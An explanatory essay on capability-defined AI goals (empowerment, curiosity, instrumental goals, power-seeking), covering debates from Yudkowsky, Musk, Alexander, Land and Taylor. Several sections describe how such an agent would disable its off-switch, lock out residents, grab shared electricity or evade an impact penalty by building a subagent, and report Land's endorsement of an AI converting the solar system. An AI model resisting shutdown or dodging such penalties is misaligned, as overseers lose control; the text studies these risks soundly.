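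Yudkowsky also accused Mijic of counting expected utility twice. The penicillin example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the mistake. Penicillin raises the sister's chance of survival from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6. If her brother also values giving penicillin for its own sake, at 0.6, then giving it scores 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. A new drug that would save her with probability 0.95 scores only 0.95, so he gives her penicillin even though the new drug is more likely to save her.

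The last part of the reply concerned objectivity. Once somebody has fixed the weighting over minds and the categories of action, "How many agents would do this?" has one correct answer, but so do "How much health is there in this region?" and "Is 91 a prime number?" Yudkowsky had earlier invented the Pebblesorters, beings who care only about making heaps with a prime number of pebbles. They would reject a heap of 91 once told that 91 is 7 times 13, but that argument would persuade nobody else. Caring that most agents want something is also a preference, and a machine that cares only about paperclips would not share it.

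Mijic at first resisted the criticism. He took Yudkowsky to mean that a moral theory is objective only if it persuades every possible mind, and he rejected that definition. He suggested calling his values "objectively canonical" instead of objectively right. After thinking it over "for a long time", he wrote in the same discussion that the criticism was largely correct. He agreed that being moved by universality was itself a preference about values, and that any preference belongs to a framework that someone could reject. He now considered "objective morality" nonsense. He thought a canonical system of values could probably be saved, "but quite frankly, who cares?" He still found the exercise worthwhile because it had given definite form to a common transhumanist attitude, which he called techno-worship, and so exposed that attitude to the same criticism.

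The argument about frameworks applies equally to Yudkowsky's own values, as he accepted. It undercuts Mijic's claim that his list has special authority, but doesn't show that the list is worse than any other. The driving argument is a stronger objection. Mijic's values can rank actions, since an agent can have more or less energy or knowledge, so the objection about the empty equation doesn't apply to them. But they rank having more energy or knowledge above having less even when the agent has no use for it, like a driver with a full tank and nowhere to go.

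### Bits as a base term

Empowerment also avoids the empty equation, because it gives each state a number of bits that does not depend on the value of any other state. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) calculate the empowerment of each state separately, using nothing from the neighbouring states.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote put an empowerment agent on a 5-by-5 grid with food in two opposite corners. Every step uses energy, an agent without energy cannot move, and the agent can tell whether a corner has food only by going there. With a horizon of five steps, the agent went to one of the corners and explored a little around it. The other corner is eight steps away, so the agent's calculation did not include it once the agent had settled. A horizon of ten steps would include it, but the number of action sequences to consider from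 each state would rise from 3,125 to almost 10 million, and the researchers left that version out because of the computation it required.

The agent found food and stayed alive without a reward for either, so a goal defined by capability can clearly direct behaviour. The grid offers little to do except stay alive, so it is harder to tell whether the goal directs the agent to anything worth doing.

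### Options that nobody spends

A voucher for any one of eight meals lets its holder bring about eight different results, so the holder's empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Once the holder has eaten, no choice of meal remains and empowerment is 0 bits. An agent that always moves to the more empowered state will therefore keep the voucher today, and tomorrow it will keep it again for the same reason. If the voucher expires at midnight, the agent has no reason to order even in the last minute, because eating and not eating both lead to 0 bits.

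Hunger only partly changes this. An agent that needs energy to keep acting can gain options by eating, which is why the agents on the food grids eat. But such an agent would choose the most nourishing of the eight meals and ignore the taste. It would also buy tools, or give up free evenings to learn a language, if it expected more options in return, but it would never have a reason to give up options just to enjoy something.

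People value options because they will eventually use one of them. Suppose a voucher holder will want exactly one of eight equally likely meals tomorrow, but doesn't yet know which. A voucher for a single fixed meal has a 12.5% chance of covering it, a voucher for any of four has a 50% chance, and a voucher for any of the eight is certain to. Measuring the options in bits doesn't track this value closely. Going from one meal to two adds 1 bit and raises the chance by 12.5 percentage points, while going from four to eight also adds 1 bit but raises the chance by 50 percentage points.

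The maximum occupancy principle avoids hoarding because it rewards the variety of what the agent actually does. Kiefer describes it as reversing the usual picture, so that an agent seeks rewards in order to keep exploring instead of exploring in order to find rewards. Its formula gives a definite answer for the voucher. Suppose the agent can only wait or order one of the eight meals, and has nothing left to do after ordering. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and only the variety of actions counts, the best policy orders a meal on about 28% of steps. But it picks each meal equally often, including any the agent would find disgusting.

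Klyubin and colleagues asked agents to keep their options open only when everything else is equal. An agent that follows this rule uses empowerment only to choose between plans that are equally good in other ways. If two routes to a restaurant are equally good, for example, it takes the one that passes a second restaurant, in case the first is full. The agent still needs another goal to give it a reason to go to dinner.

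### Equal options, unequal futures

Imagine two towns where people can take the same jobs, visit the same places and make the same things, but in one of them everybody has a constant toothache that never stops them from doing anything. Every option in one town has a counterpart in the other, so both have the same empowerment. As with the coin that could launch a missile, the number of bits does not depend on what the results mean.

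Suffering usually limits what people can do. Severe pain makes it hard to work or think, so an agent that aims to keep its options open has a reason to avoid its own pain. But this aim gives the right answer only when pain and incapacity go together. If a medicine stopped the pain but made the patient drowsy, it would lower the patient's capability score, and a patient trying to maximize that score would refuse it and stay in pain.

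The ability to cause suffering can raise an agent's empowerment. Suppose an agent gets a dial that sets another creature's pain to any of 16 levels, and it can observe the result. If the dial doesn't interfere with the agent's other choices, it adds $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits of empowerment. The agent has no reason to prefer any setting, including zero, but it would object to losing the dial because that would reduce its empowerment.

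### Empty, or filled in by the designer

These cases suggest that a goal of pure capability, with no base term, doesn't rank any actions. A goal can rank actions only if somebody has chosen which states, actions, goals and horizon to count, and those choices give the goal its content. The critic says that a designer who makes these choices has put in values without admitting it.

Some choices that look like technical details can change what the agent does. In one experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an agent shares a grid with a pet that wanders at random, and can open or close a fence with a lever. When the agent values only the variety of its own actions, the fence is open about half the time, and the pet spends most of its time on the side where it began. When the agent gives equal weight to the unpredictability of the next state, it leaves the fence open almost all the time. Ramírez-Ruiz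 and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. The result depends on their decision to include the pet's position in the agent's state and on the weight they chose. The pet's welfare plays no role, so the agent would do the same for a leaf blowing about at random.

How the designer measures variety matters just as much. If it is measured relative to picking at random among the available actions, as in some related methods, the preference for having more actions disappears. A state with two actions is worth up to 1 bit under the original measure and a state with eight up to 3 bits, but both are worth at most zero under the relative measure.

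The same problem arises if capability means being able to achieve many different goals. A workshop that serves six of the ten goals on a list scores higher than a library that serves four. If someone adds five goals that require books, the library scores higher, by nine to six.

How serious the dilemma is depends on what the goal is for. Every objective needs a description of the world, and it is not a flaw in a chess program that its content comes from the rules of chess. A robot's motors and sensors supply a natural list of actions and observations, which is far easier to specify than human values, and a designer who uses that list has not made a moral choice in the ordinary sense. The second half of the dilemma is therefore hardly an objection for a training aid or a pole-balancing robot, where engineers can try several horizons and keep the one that works.

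This is a serious objection to the claim that capability is a neutral goal, one that a system could pursue without anybody having decided what matters. Some philosophers think that certain values follow from being an agent at all, which would give the goal content that no designer had to choose. Without an argument of that kind, the choices need another justification.

Adding more detail to the states does not solve the problem of the two towns. If the agent's sensors register toothache, then toothache and comfort count as different results, and being able to bring about either one is an extra option, but the agent still has no reason to prefer comfort. Designers usually supply such a preference by declaring some states to be dead ends, as with the pole that must stay within 36 degrees. A designer could also declare every future that contains great suffering a dead end, and the agent would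 avoid those futures, but the designer would then be the one specifying that suffering is bad.

The difficulty grows with the system's abilities. A small robot is limited to the sensors it was built with, but an advanced AI could add new ones, or build devices whose only function is to give it more distinguishable results, like the lamps at the end of the corridor. To prevent this, the designer would have to specify which differences in the world count as real options, which is much of the work that a capability-defined goal was supposed to save.

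### Instrumental goals all the way up

In *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing than Terminal Goals*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) think that a system could still get something useful from instrumental goals by copying their form rather than collecting the things those goals usually aim at. Their example is a person whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake. This person doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if the oven melts while they are pursuing the instrumental goal of getting cocoa powder, they can no longer bake the cake. The instrumental goal therefore comes with unstated constraints against wrecking anything else the cake requires.

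In a restaurant the constraints become broader. A chef whose final goal is the restaurant's success doesn't know what the next customers will order, so it makes sense to avoid ruining any tool or wasting any ingredient that might be needed. Other chefs are working on other dishes, so the chef should put the eggs back where colleagues expect them, or say where they are. Nearly every dish also requires clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who cared only about one cake might seize all of these at the start, but one who cares about the restaurant keeps them available to the others and clears a counter when that is easy.

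Wentworth and Lorell think this resembles corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down without resisting. They then ask whether a mind needs a final goal at all, or whether all its goals, even those at the top, could be instrumental. Such a mind would keep track of the things that most agents need for their plans, try not to get in any agent's way, and make its own behaviour easy to predict and inspect. It would leave those things for others to use, whereas Mijic's agent gathers them.

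Taken literally, the proposal runs into the empty equation. The chef leaves clean plates for colleagues because they all work for the restaurant. Wentworth and Lorell concede that the same chef might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. If the restaurant's success is no longer a goal, the chef loses that reason to leave the plates. The agent can still leave them if it respects other agents' needs for no further reason, but then this respect is a final goal in the usual sense, and "top-level instrumental goal" describes what that goal contains. Wentworth and Lorell may accept this, since they care about the friendly constraints rather than the label. But the goal's content then comes from the other agents' aims, and someone has to specify which agents count.

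They also say the proposal works only if instrumental convergence is strong enough. If most plans depend on the same few resources, an agent that leaves those resources alone will seldom obstruct anybody. Philosophers dispute whether convergence is that strong, and even strong convergence would leave some things people value unprotected. A box of letters from a dead grandmother is useful for almost no one's plans, so an agent that protects only widely useful things would have no reason to spare it. Much of what people care about most is like this, because they value it as an end and not as a resource.

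People's plans can also conflict. The key to an apartment is useful to both the person who lives there and a burglar. Leaving it where anyone can find it helps both, while hiding it from either one gets in that person's way. In the restaurant, the chefs can settle such conflicts by asking which dish matters more for business, because they share that goal. Without a shared goal, the rule against getting in anyone's way can't determine what to do when every available action gets in someone's way.

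Wentworth and Lorell present the idea as a starting point for research. They want a mathematical account of how an instrumental goal, with its implied constraints, differs from a final one. They also suggest training a system to solve problems together with many copies of itself, as in the restaurant, to see whether it learns the habits of a considerate chef. Someone would still have to choose a goal for this training, because the copies would need problems to solve.

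## Would an AI that seeks power or knowledge for its own sake be safe for people?

The formulas for empowerment and curiosity contain no term for people. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) notes that such motivations depend only on how an agent and its environment affect each other, with no meaning attached to any state in advance. Engineers can therefore use the same formula in a maze and in a robot. But the formula also treats people as part of the environment, so the agent has a reason to treat them well only when doing so raises its score.

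### Off-switches, neighbours and shared resources

A switched-off robot has an empowerment of 0 bits, like the dead agent in the maze, because nothing it could do affects what its sensors register later. Even the risk of a shutdown lowers the score. Suppose a robot can bring about 16 different results, which gives it 4 bits of empowerment, but has a one in four chance of being switched off before it acts. Its later observation reveals which action it chose three times out of four and reveals nothing the rest of the time, so its empowerment is 3 bits. Disabling the switch would bring it back to 4 bits.

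A short horizon postpones this conflict. An agent that looks 15 steps ahead, like the block-builder of Salge and colleagues, does not account for a shutdown planned for step 20. Five steps later, the shutdown comes within its horizon, and the agent has 15 steps left to prevent it.

Anyone who can block the agent's actions also lowers its score. If a robot can enter any of eight rooms and a resident locks six of them, its empowerment falls from 3 bits to 1. A resident can also lower the score without trying to stop the robot. Suppose the robot can turn a hall lamp on or off, and a resident flips the switch one time in ten for their own reasons. Like the faulty wiring in the corridor, this reduces the lamp's contribution from 1 bit to 0.53, and the robot could recover the difference by locking the resident out of the hall. A person who reliably fetches whichever of 16 objects the robot asks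 for can add up to 4 bits. The robot therefore scores higher with obedient people than with people who make their own choices.

Shared resources cause a similar problem. Suppose two robots on an open grid have enough electricity between them for ten steps. If each takes half, each can reach 61 cells, which gives it 5.93 bits of empowerment. If one takes all of it, that robot can reach 221 cells and has 7.79 bits, while the other cannot move and has none. The first robot gains less than 2 bits and the second loses almost 6, but the first robot's goal counts only its own bits.

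In 2018 Christian Guckelsberger, Christoph Salge and Julian Togelius designed a dungeon-game enemy that chooses actions to reduce the player's empowerment. When they changed the level, the rules or the enemy's abilities, the enemy obstructed the player in new ways that no one had scripted. The study was exploratory and did not measure how common this behaviour was. It shows that an agent can be a versatile opponent without any concept of harm, by reducing someone's options.

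That enemy's goal referred to the player, though. An agent that maximises only its own empowerment gives no weight to people's options and would obstruct them only where it gained something. In a large world with plenty of electricity and no off-switch, it might never do so. A more capable agent is more dangerous because it can find more ways to gain control by limiting people's options.

### A penalty for gaining power

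A measure related to empowerment can also restrain an agent. In 2020 Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. Their agent has an ordinary task and a set of auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. For each possible action, it calculates how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal afterwards, and how well it could do so if it did nothing at that step instead. Any difference counts against the action. In a simplified form, the agent's reward is

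$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could expect to collect for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$, $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing, $N$ is the number of auxiliary goals, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose somebody is about to switch off a cleaning robot. The robot could earn another 3 points for cleaning by disabling the switch. It could then also earn 10 points on each auxiliary goal, compared with 1 if it does nothing. The average difference is 9, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalty is 4.5 points. This is more than the 3 points gained, so the robot scores higher by leaving the switch alone.

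The penalty has to cover gains in ability as well as losses, since a robot that disables its off-switch loses no ability. Turner and colleagues tested this in a small grid world. The agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, and the agent with the full penalty did not. Randomly generated auxiliary goals worked, so the goals didn't have to resemble anything people want. In a later paper from the same year, a single random goal was enough to prevent many side effects in larger worlds based on Conway's *Game of Life*, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules.

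The method measures only the agent's own abilities, so it does not penalize an action that hurts someone but leaves those abilities unchanged. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that an agent could also avoid the penalty by building a second agent to do the work and then limiting its own abilities to what they would have been anyway. The method also needs a task from outside, because in an agent whose only goal is to gain abilities, it would penalize everything the agent is trying to do.

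### Musk's case for a curious AI

Elon Musk has argued since 2023 that curiosity would make a superintelligent AI safe. In an online talk about his new company xAI on 14 July of that year, he said he thought the safest system would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He said a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence, and that the solar system's other planets, moons and asteroids combined are probably less interesting than humanity.

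These goals appeal partly because nobody has to write down a morality. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) quotes Musk as saying that anyone who tries to program morality has to ask whose morality it should be. Musk also worried about the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous double of a Nintendo character. The idea is that training an AI to be good also teaches it what the opposite is, so a small disturbance might turn it into that opposite.

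Musk later expanded the list to truth, beauty and curiosity in a podcast with the Indian businessman Nikhil Kamath, covered in Newsio's *elon musk lists his three most important ingredients for ai* (2025). According to an undated version on the quotation site Quotewise, truth keeps an AI from going insane, curiosity fosters humanity, and a sense of beauty makes for a great future. It also claims that an AI that cares about all three "will care about us".

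Elon Musk returned to the subject with his biographer Walter Isaacson in the first episode of the podcast *The Builders*, released on 20 October 2026. According to an edited Chinese translation, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* ("Musk's latest interview", 2026), he argued that a curious system would see human civilisation as a valuable example of evolution, and that a human society spreading to several planets would offer it far more information than a dead universe. He expected a superintelligence to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, setting a boundary and otherwise leaving them alone.

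Musk has a separate argument for truth-seeking, which he often illustrates with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the crew to their destination and to hide the purpose of the journey from them, and it reconciles the two by killing the crew. Musk concludes that nobody should force an AI to lie. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, takes the story as a warning about machines that deliver what people asked for instead of what they wanted. On his reading, an order to understand the universe could go wrong in the same way.

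### What curiosity does to its objects

Alexander's main objection is an analogy with biologists, who find fruit flies fascinating but whose interest seldom benefits the flies. Finding something interesting is different from wishing it well. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or make half of humanity happy and keep the other half miserable as a control group. Alexander notes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, and once they knew, went back to other experiments, such as testing how long rats would struggle before drowning.

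An agent's information gain from an observation cannot, on average, exceed the observation's entropy, so the agent learns little from events it can already predict. If it is 99% sure what a family will do at breakfast, it can gain at most 0.08 bits on average by watching them. If it has no idea whether the same family would share its last food in a famine, it could gain up to 1 bit by watching them in one. A curious agent therefore has a reason to put people in situations where it cannot yet predict what they will do, and those may be situations that people try hard to avoid.

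An AI could also study people without leaving their society intact. Alexander suggests that it might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations, perhaps crude ones, if those took fewer resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else to be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not a particularly efficient means of producing truths. They make this argument in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

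An agent that wants only knowledge would leave resources to people only as long as people were a better source of knowledge than other uses of those resources. It could plausibly delay harming them, because extinction is permanent and an agent unsure whether it has learned everything about people has a reason to keep them available. Sparing humanity would also require giving up very little, since Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light and a superintelligence could use nearly all the rest. But even that tiny share could power some other experiment, and detailed scans of people might preserve most of what the agent still wanted to know.

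The nature reserve has the same weakness. People protect chimpanzees partly because they care about them, but chimpanzees are still endangered.

### Compared with what?

An agent that maximises knowledge would compare humanity with everything else it could do or make, not just with rocks and empty space, as Musk does. Alexander asks whether humans are more interesting than intelligent lizard-people would be, particularly after the AI has spent a thousand years studying humans. Mowshowitz objects to Musk's remark that robots would be less interesting because they are all the same, since an AI that wanted variety could build different kinds of robots.

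Musk gave a fuller defence in a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. Patel thought that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humanity were three separate aims. Musk answered that the first includes the other two. He argued that understanding requires intelligence and, he thinks, consciousness, so the amount of both has to grow, and that a system that wants to understand the universe will want to know where humanity is going.

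The first step of this argument does not require human beings, since Musk expects nearly all future intelligence to be artificial. The second step is weaker than it looks, because an agent can make the world easier to understand by making it simpler. Mowshowitz replies that if it doesn't matter who does the understanding, the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer when the answer is "nowhere". In Alexander's extreme example, an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system could get complete knowledge by emptying the solar system.

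Whether a truth-seeking AI succeeds by simplifying the world depends on how truth-seeking is formally defined. If the AI is rewarded for information gain, it loses a source of reward when it destroys something it has not yet studied, so it has no reason to empty an unexplored solar system. If it instead wants its present beliefs to be accurate, it does have a reason, because an empty solar system is easier to describe accurately.

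Musk's example of Wernher von Braun, a rocket engineer who worked for Nazi Germany, shows another gap. Musk argued that even physicists under the Nazis and in the Soviet Union had to seek the truth for their work to succeed, and that someone who cannot escape such a system will do physics within it. If so, a commitment to truth can help engineers build working rockets without affecting what the rockets are aimed at.

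### Would people stay interesting?

Prediction error, one of the main measures of curiosity, gives little support to the claim that humanity would hold a superintelligence's attention permanently. An agent rewarded for prediction error finds people less rewarding as it gets better at predicting them. The remaining error comes from behaviour the agent cannot learn to predict, and it can get more unpredictability with less effort by watching static on a television.

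If the reward is information gain, a sample of people may be almost as good as all of them. Suppose an agent wants to know how likely people are to return a lost wallet, and starts out treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. It tests people one at a time, and each decision depends on the same unknown probability. The average amount it learns about that probability is as follows:

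| People tested | Total information gained |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 bits |
| 10,000 | 6.0 bits |
| 4 billion | 15.3 bits |
| 8 billion | 15.8 bits |

Each doubling of a large sample adds only half a bit of information, so the agent learns just half a bit from the last 4 billion people combined. It learns well over a third of the total from the first 10,000, about one person in 800,000.

A defender can object that humanity, unlike a single unknown number, can keep giving the agent new things to learn, because people have different histories, influence one another and keep having children whose lives nobody has yet observed. This is the best case for Musk's view, and it may hold for a long time if societies are too complicated to predict without watching them. But it gives the agent a reason to value only what it hasn't yet learned about people, so it would promote their welfare only by accident.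 People would also have to compete with every artificial world the agent could design as a source of new information.

Rewarding compression progress has much the same result. Once the agent stops finding shorter ways to describe what people do, it gets no reward from new records of human life, however rich they are. Any society would find it hard to provide as much reward as Yudkowsky's encryption device, which produces nearly the highest possible reward on demand.

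Measuring how much information something contains does not help either. A page of random letters contains 4.7 bits per letter, while Shannon estimated that ordinary English contains only about 1. By that standard, random letters are more interesting than anything people write, so Alexander imagines an AI that replaces people with random noise. He suspects that under most formal definitions of curiosity, something people would find very dull scores higher than people do.

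### Getting the right curiosity, and keeping control

Even if the right kind of curiosity were safe, developers would have to produce it through training. Alexander imagines an AI rewarded for every action that looks curious. It discovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune's moons, so it passes every test. But its actual goal might be to know about every atom, which would have led to the same expeditions. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and later forbid people to have children because children would make the world more complicated. Rewards cannot favour one of these goals over another if they all lead to the same behaviour during training.

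Yudkowsky and Soares use xAI's chatbot, Grok, as an example of how little control developers have. In 2025, after xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk complained that Grok had been too eager to please and that changing its instructions didn't solve the problem, which he said lay deeper in the model. The episode is weak evidence about a superintelligence trained for curiosity, because it concerns a chatbot's instructions, but it does show that a developer who asks for truth-seeking may get something quite different.

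Alexander accepts that this difficulty affects every proposed goal, but he thinks it is harder to correct when the goal is curiosity. Developers can test whether a system follows orders on ordinary office work long before it becomes superintelligent, while a maximally curious system has less obvious commercial use. If they later ask the curious system to help make its successors safe, it might prefer to study something else, such as insects. Developers can also tell an AI that follows orders to be curious and later tell it to stop, but telling it to stop no longer works once curiosity is its final goal. A curious agent also has a reason to resist being switched off, as a self-empowering one does, because it can't learn while it is off.

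Musk told Patel that people will not remain in charge of something vastly more intelligent than they are, so the most they can do is give it good values. Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that people could instead call for an international ban on developing superintelligence. Alexander sympathises with Musk's reluctance to impose one person's morality on everyone, but argues that whoever makes curiosity the AI's goal is also choosing its values, and that nobody can undo that choice if it turns out badly.

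He finds the Waluigi effect less convincing. In 2023 he knew of few persuasive cases in real language models, and in his experience, OpenAI's strict training of ChatGPT against Nazism had not made it praise Hitler. If the effect were real, a curious AI could turn into one that prefers moon dust to cities, so Musk's plan would be at risk too.

Musk has also added direct concern for people to the goal of curiosity. He told Patel that he would remind Grok "to expand human consciousness", a separate instruction that would be unnecessary if curiosity were enough. In an interview with *Tablet* magazine on 1 December 2026 (also published by Huxiu in an edited Chinese translation), he praised another goal, which he had heard years earlier at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico. The AI would maximise humanity's overall freedom of action, letting people do what they want as long as they don't harm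 others. People's abilities would be part of this goal, whether or not the AI found people interesting.

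## Would every advanced intelligence come to seek more intelligence?

Musk treats curiosity as a goal that developers would have to give an AI. The English philosopher Nick Land thinks it matters little in the long run which goal they choose, because a sufficiently advanced mind will end up seeking more intelligence whatever its makers wanted. Land wrote in 1994 that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". D'Ancona writes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* that tech billionaires and far-right thinkers have since taken up his vision.

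### Land's argument

Land starts from Omohundro's drives, such as self-preservation, but doesn't regard them only as means to other goals. In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, the blogger Pollack quotes Land's claim that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Land argues that nature has only produced final goals by exaggerating something useful. For instance, people enjoy sweet food for its own sake because a taste for it led their ancestors to calories.

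Part of Land's case is about competition. A mind that works on its own intelligence gets better at whatever it does next, including improving itself again. He expects it to beat a mind that has to divert effort to some other goal.

Land also argues that refusing greater intelligence to protect one's current values is self-defeating. In a well-known thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he can foresee that people would die. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he can't foresee without that added intelligence. Land calls the desire to take it the "will-to-think". In his view, anyone who refuses is trusting something other than intelligence to decide what is right, but people who argue for refusing are already relying on thought to settle the question.

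Finally, Land welcomes the outcome. In one story from AI safety, a machine answers questions in return for presses of a reward button. It wins people's trust and then converts the Earth into equipment for pressing the button. Land advised the machine to forget the button, improve its own intelligence and turn the solar system into computers. One objection is that this would doom humanity, but Land dismissed it as an expression of fear.

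Someone could accept the prediction about competition and reject the rest. It might even be a reason to prevent the competition.

### Intelligence as a means

Gandhi has more choices than Land gives him. He could look for a way to become more intelligent that puts his values at less risk, or he could first try to work out when a change of values is a mistake. He could also think the matter through and decline, since thinking about the pill doesn't commit him to taking it.

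An agent must want to think in order to become intelligent, but it can want this as a means to another goal. A machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips could spend a million years improving its intelligence, and start making paperclips only when further improvement would no longer help it make more. Until then, it might behave just like a machine that valued intelligence for its own sake. Reflection would give it no reason to change its goal, because it would judge any new goal by how many paperclips it expected to result from adopting it.

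Land's account of how values arose also fits his opponents' view fairly well. If evolution turned useful things into final goals, it produced many different ones, including friendship, music and sweet food. Few people treat intelligence as their highest aim.

Urbanomic's *Artificial Will*, a chapter of the book *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, offers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on competition. It uses Friedrich Nietzsche's concept of the will to power against defenders of orthogonality, such as Bostrom, and against "neorationalists" such as Reza Negarestani, who thinks that a true intelligence must be able to reshape its own goals indefinitely. Both groups hold that facts about how minds work cannot settle what minds ought to pursue. *Artificial Will* responds that nobody can pursue any goal without means such as creativity, resources and better thinking. It concludes that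 every intelligent system must have a drive to acquire means, and that this drive is its true end.

Intelligence is plausibly useful for almost any goal, but it doesn't follow that every advanced intelligence would value it for its own sake or seek ever more of it. Everyone who buys something needs money, but most buyers want it only for what they are buying. Similarly, a reader needs light, but a reader who has a good lamp has no reason to keep adding more.

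### The cost of keeping a goal

In 2026 one of Land's defenders restated his case more modestly. The writer concedes that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence does not make a mind friendly to people, but argues that very capable systems are unlikely to keep a simple and arbitrary goal under real competition.

A fixed goal, such as making paperclips, has to survive changes in how the system understands the world. "Paperclip" is a category people use for everyday objects, and it doesn't appear in fundamental physics. Whenever the system adopts a new theory of what exists, it has to work out again what counts as a paperclip. Rivals that pursue capability directly can put that effort into competing.

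How much this matters depends on how the work of keeping track of a goal grows. Suppose a capability-seeker grows by 10% a year and a paperclip maximiser by 9.9%, because keeping track of its goal always uses up a hundredth of its growth. After 100 years the capability-seeker is about 10% larger, and after 10,000 years it is about 9,000 times larger. But if each new theory requires only a fixed amount of translation, that work shrinks to almost nothing compared with the system's resources, since the definition of a paperclip needn't get longer as the machine using it grows. The writer gives no reason to expect the work to keep pace with growth.

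A system that pursued more intelligence would also have to reinterpret that goal whenever its picture of the world changed. Under Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, it would have to decide again which environments count and for how much. It could avoid such questions by doing whatever helped it grow, but then it would be pursuing growth, which doesn't always require intelligence. Bacteria, for example, have been competing for billions of years without evolving brains.

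Selection also needs competitors. A system that gained a decisive lead could suppress its rivals and keep even an inefficient goal. Land's defender replies that the winner could never relax, because it would have to repair itself, control its own descendants and prepare for threats it could not fully predict, all of which takes intelligence. This explains why a dominant system would stay intelligent, but not why intelligence would replace paperclips as its goal. Few people come to regard immunity as the purpose of life, even though their bodies fight infections all their lives.

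The defender adds that real neural networks are messy and don't preserve their goals as reliably as an ideal utility maximiser would, so their goals may well drift. But drift alone does not make intelligence a more likely goal than any other.

Even if systems that seek more intelligence outcompeted the others, that wouldn't make their goal the right one. Pollack accepts that human values may be only products of evolution. He replies that, if so, nothing in nature obliges anyone to value intelligence either, and he is free to prefer healthy and happy human societies.

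### Goals that change without converging

The researcher Jessica Taylor credits Land with inspiring many of her thoughts on the subject but rejects his conclusion. Her essay *The Obliqueness Thesis* borrows Yudkowsky's distinction between weak and strong orthogonality. Weak orthogonality is roughly the thesis that Bostrom defends. Strong orthogonality adds that combining intelligence with a particular goal involves no difficulty beyond that of computing how to achieve the goal. Taylor thinks that strong orthogonality is false, and so is the opposite extreme, which she calls diagonality, the view that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, she thinks agents would move at a slant.

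Taylor argues that agents with limited intelligence can't have fully consistent preferences, because checking for consistency takes too much computation. More intelligent agents can find and remove more contradictions, such as the preferences that send Omohundro's traveller in circles between three cities. Greater intelligence therefore changes how consistent preferences are more than what they are for, since two perfectly consistent agents can still want opposite things. Taylor agrees that they can, and this is one of her reasons for rejecting diagonality.

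She also doubts that a mind divides neatly into beliefs, which improve with thought, and values, which stay fixed. The same behaviour can fit different combinations of the two. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20% chance of rain and would pay 10 euros to avoid getting soaked, while Ben thinks the chance is 40% and would pay 5. Both expect to lose 2 euros' worth of comfort by going out without an umbrella, so both will rent one if it costs less than that. Nobody could tell from their rentals whether they differ in beliefs and values or agree on both.

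Taylor's example of a mind that doesn't divide is logical induction, a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Many programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets it can. Statements that can be neither proved nor disproved may end up with almost any probability, so the procedure allows something like arbitrary values. But these statements are hard to identify in advance, and the procedure keeps adjusting their probabilities to fit the rest, so no part of it stays fixed while the others learn.

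Taylor's argument about world-models resembles that of Land's defender but doesn't rely on competition. Suppose someone wants to remain the same person and takes this to mean being made of the same atoms. They then learn that physics doesn't distinguish between two atoms of the same kind in the same state. They must drop the wish or reinterpret it, and the old wish doesn't determine how. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating a utility function from one account of what exists to another, and says she would change her mind about this argument if someone found one.

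Taylor acknowledges that her arguments are informal, and they give people little reassurance. She expects a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser to agree on their plans for perhaps millions of years. Both would convert much of the Earth into computers, collect more of the Sun's energy and send probes across the galaxy. They would disagree about what to build afterwards.

### A mathematical definition of power

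Mathematical work on instrumental convergence leaves aside whether goals change, and asks which actions would suit most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power as its average ability to achieve a range of goals. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The power of state $s$ is

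$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

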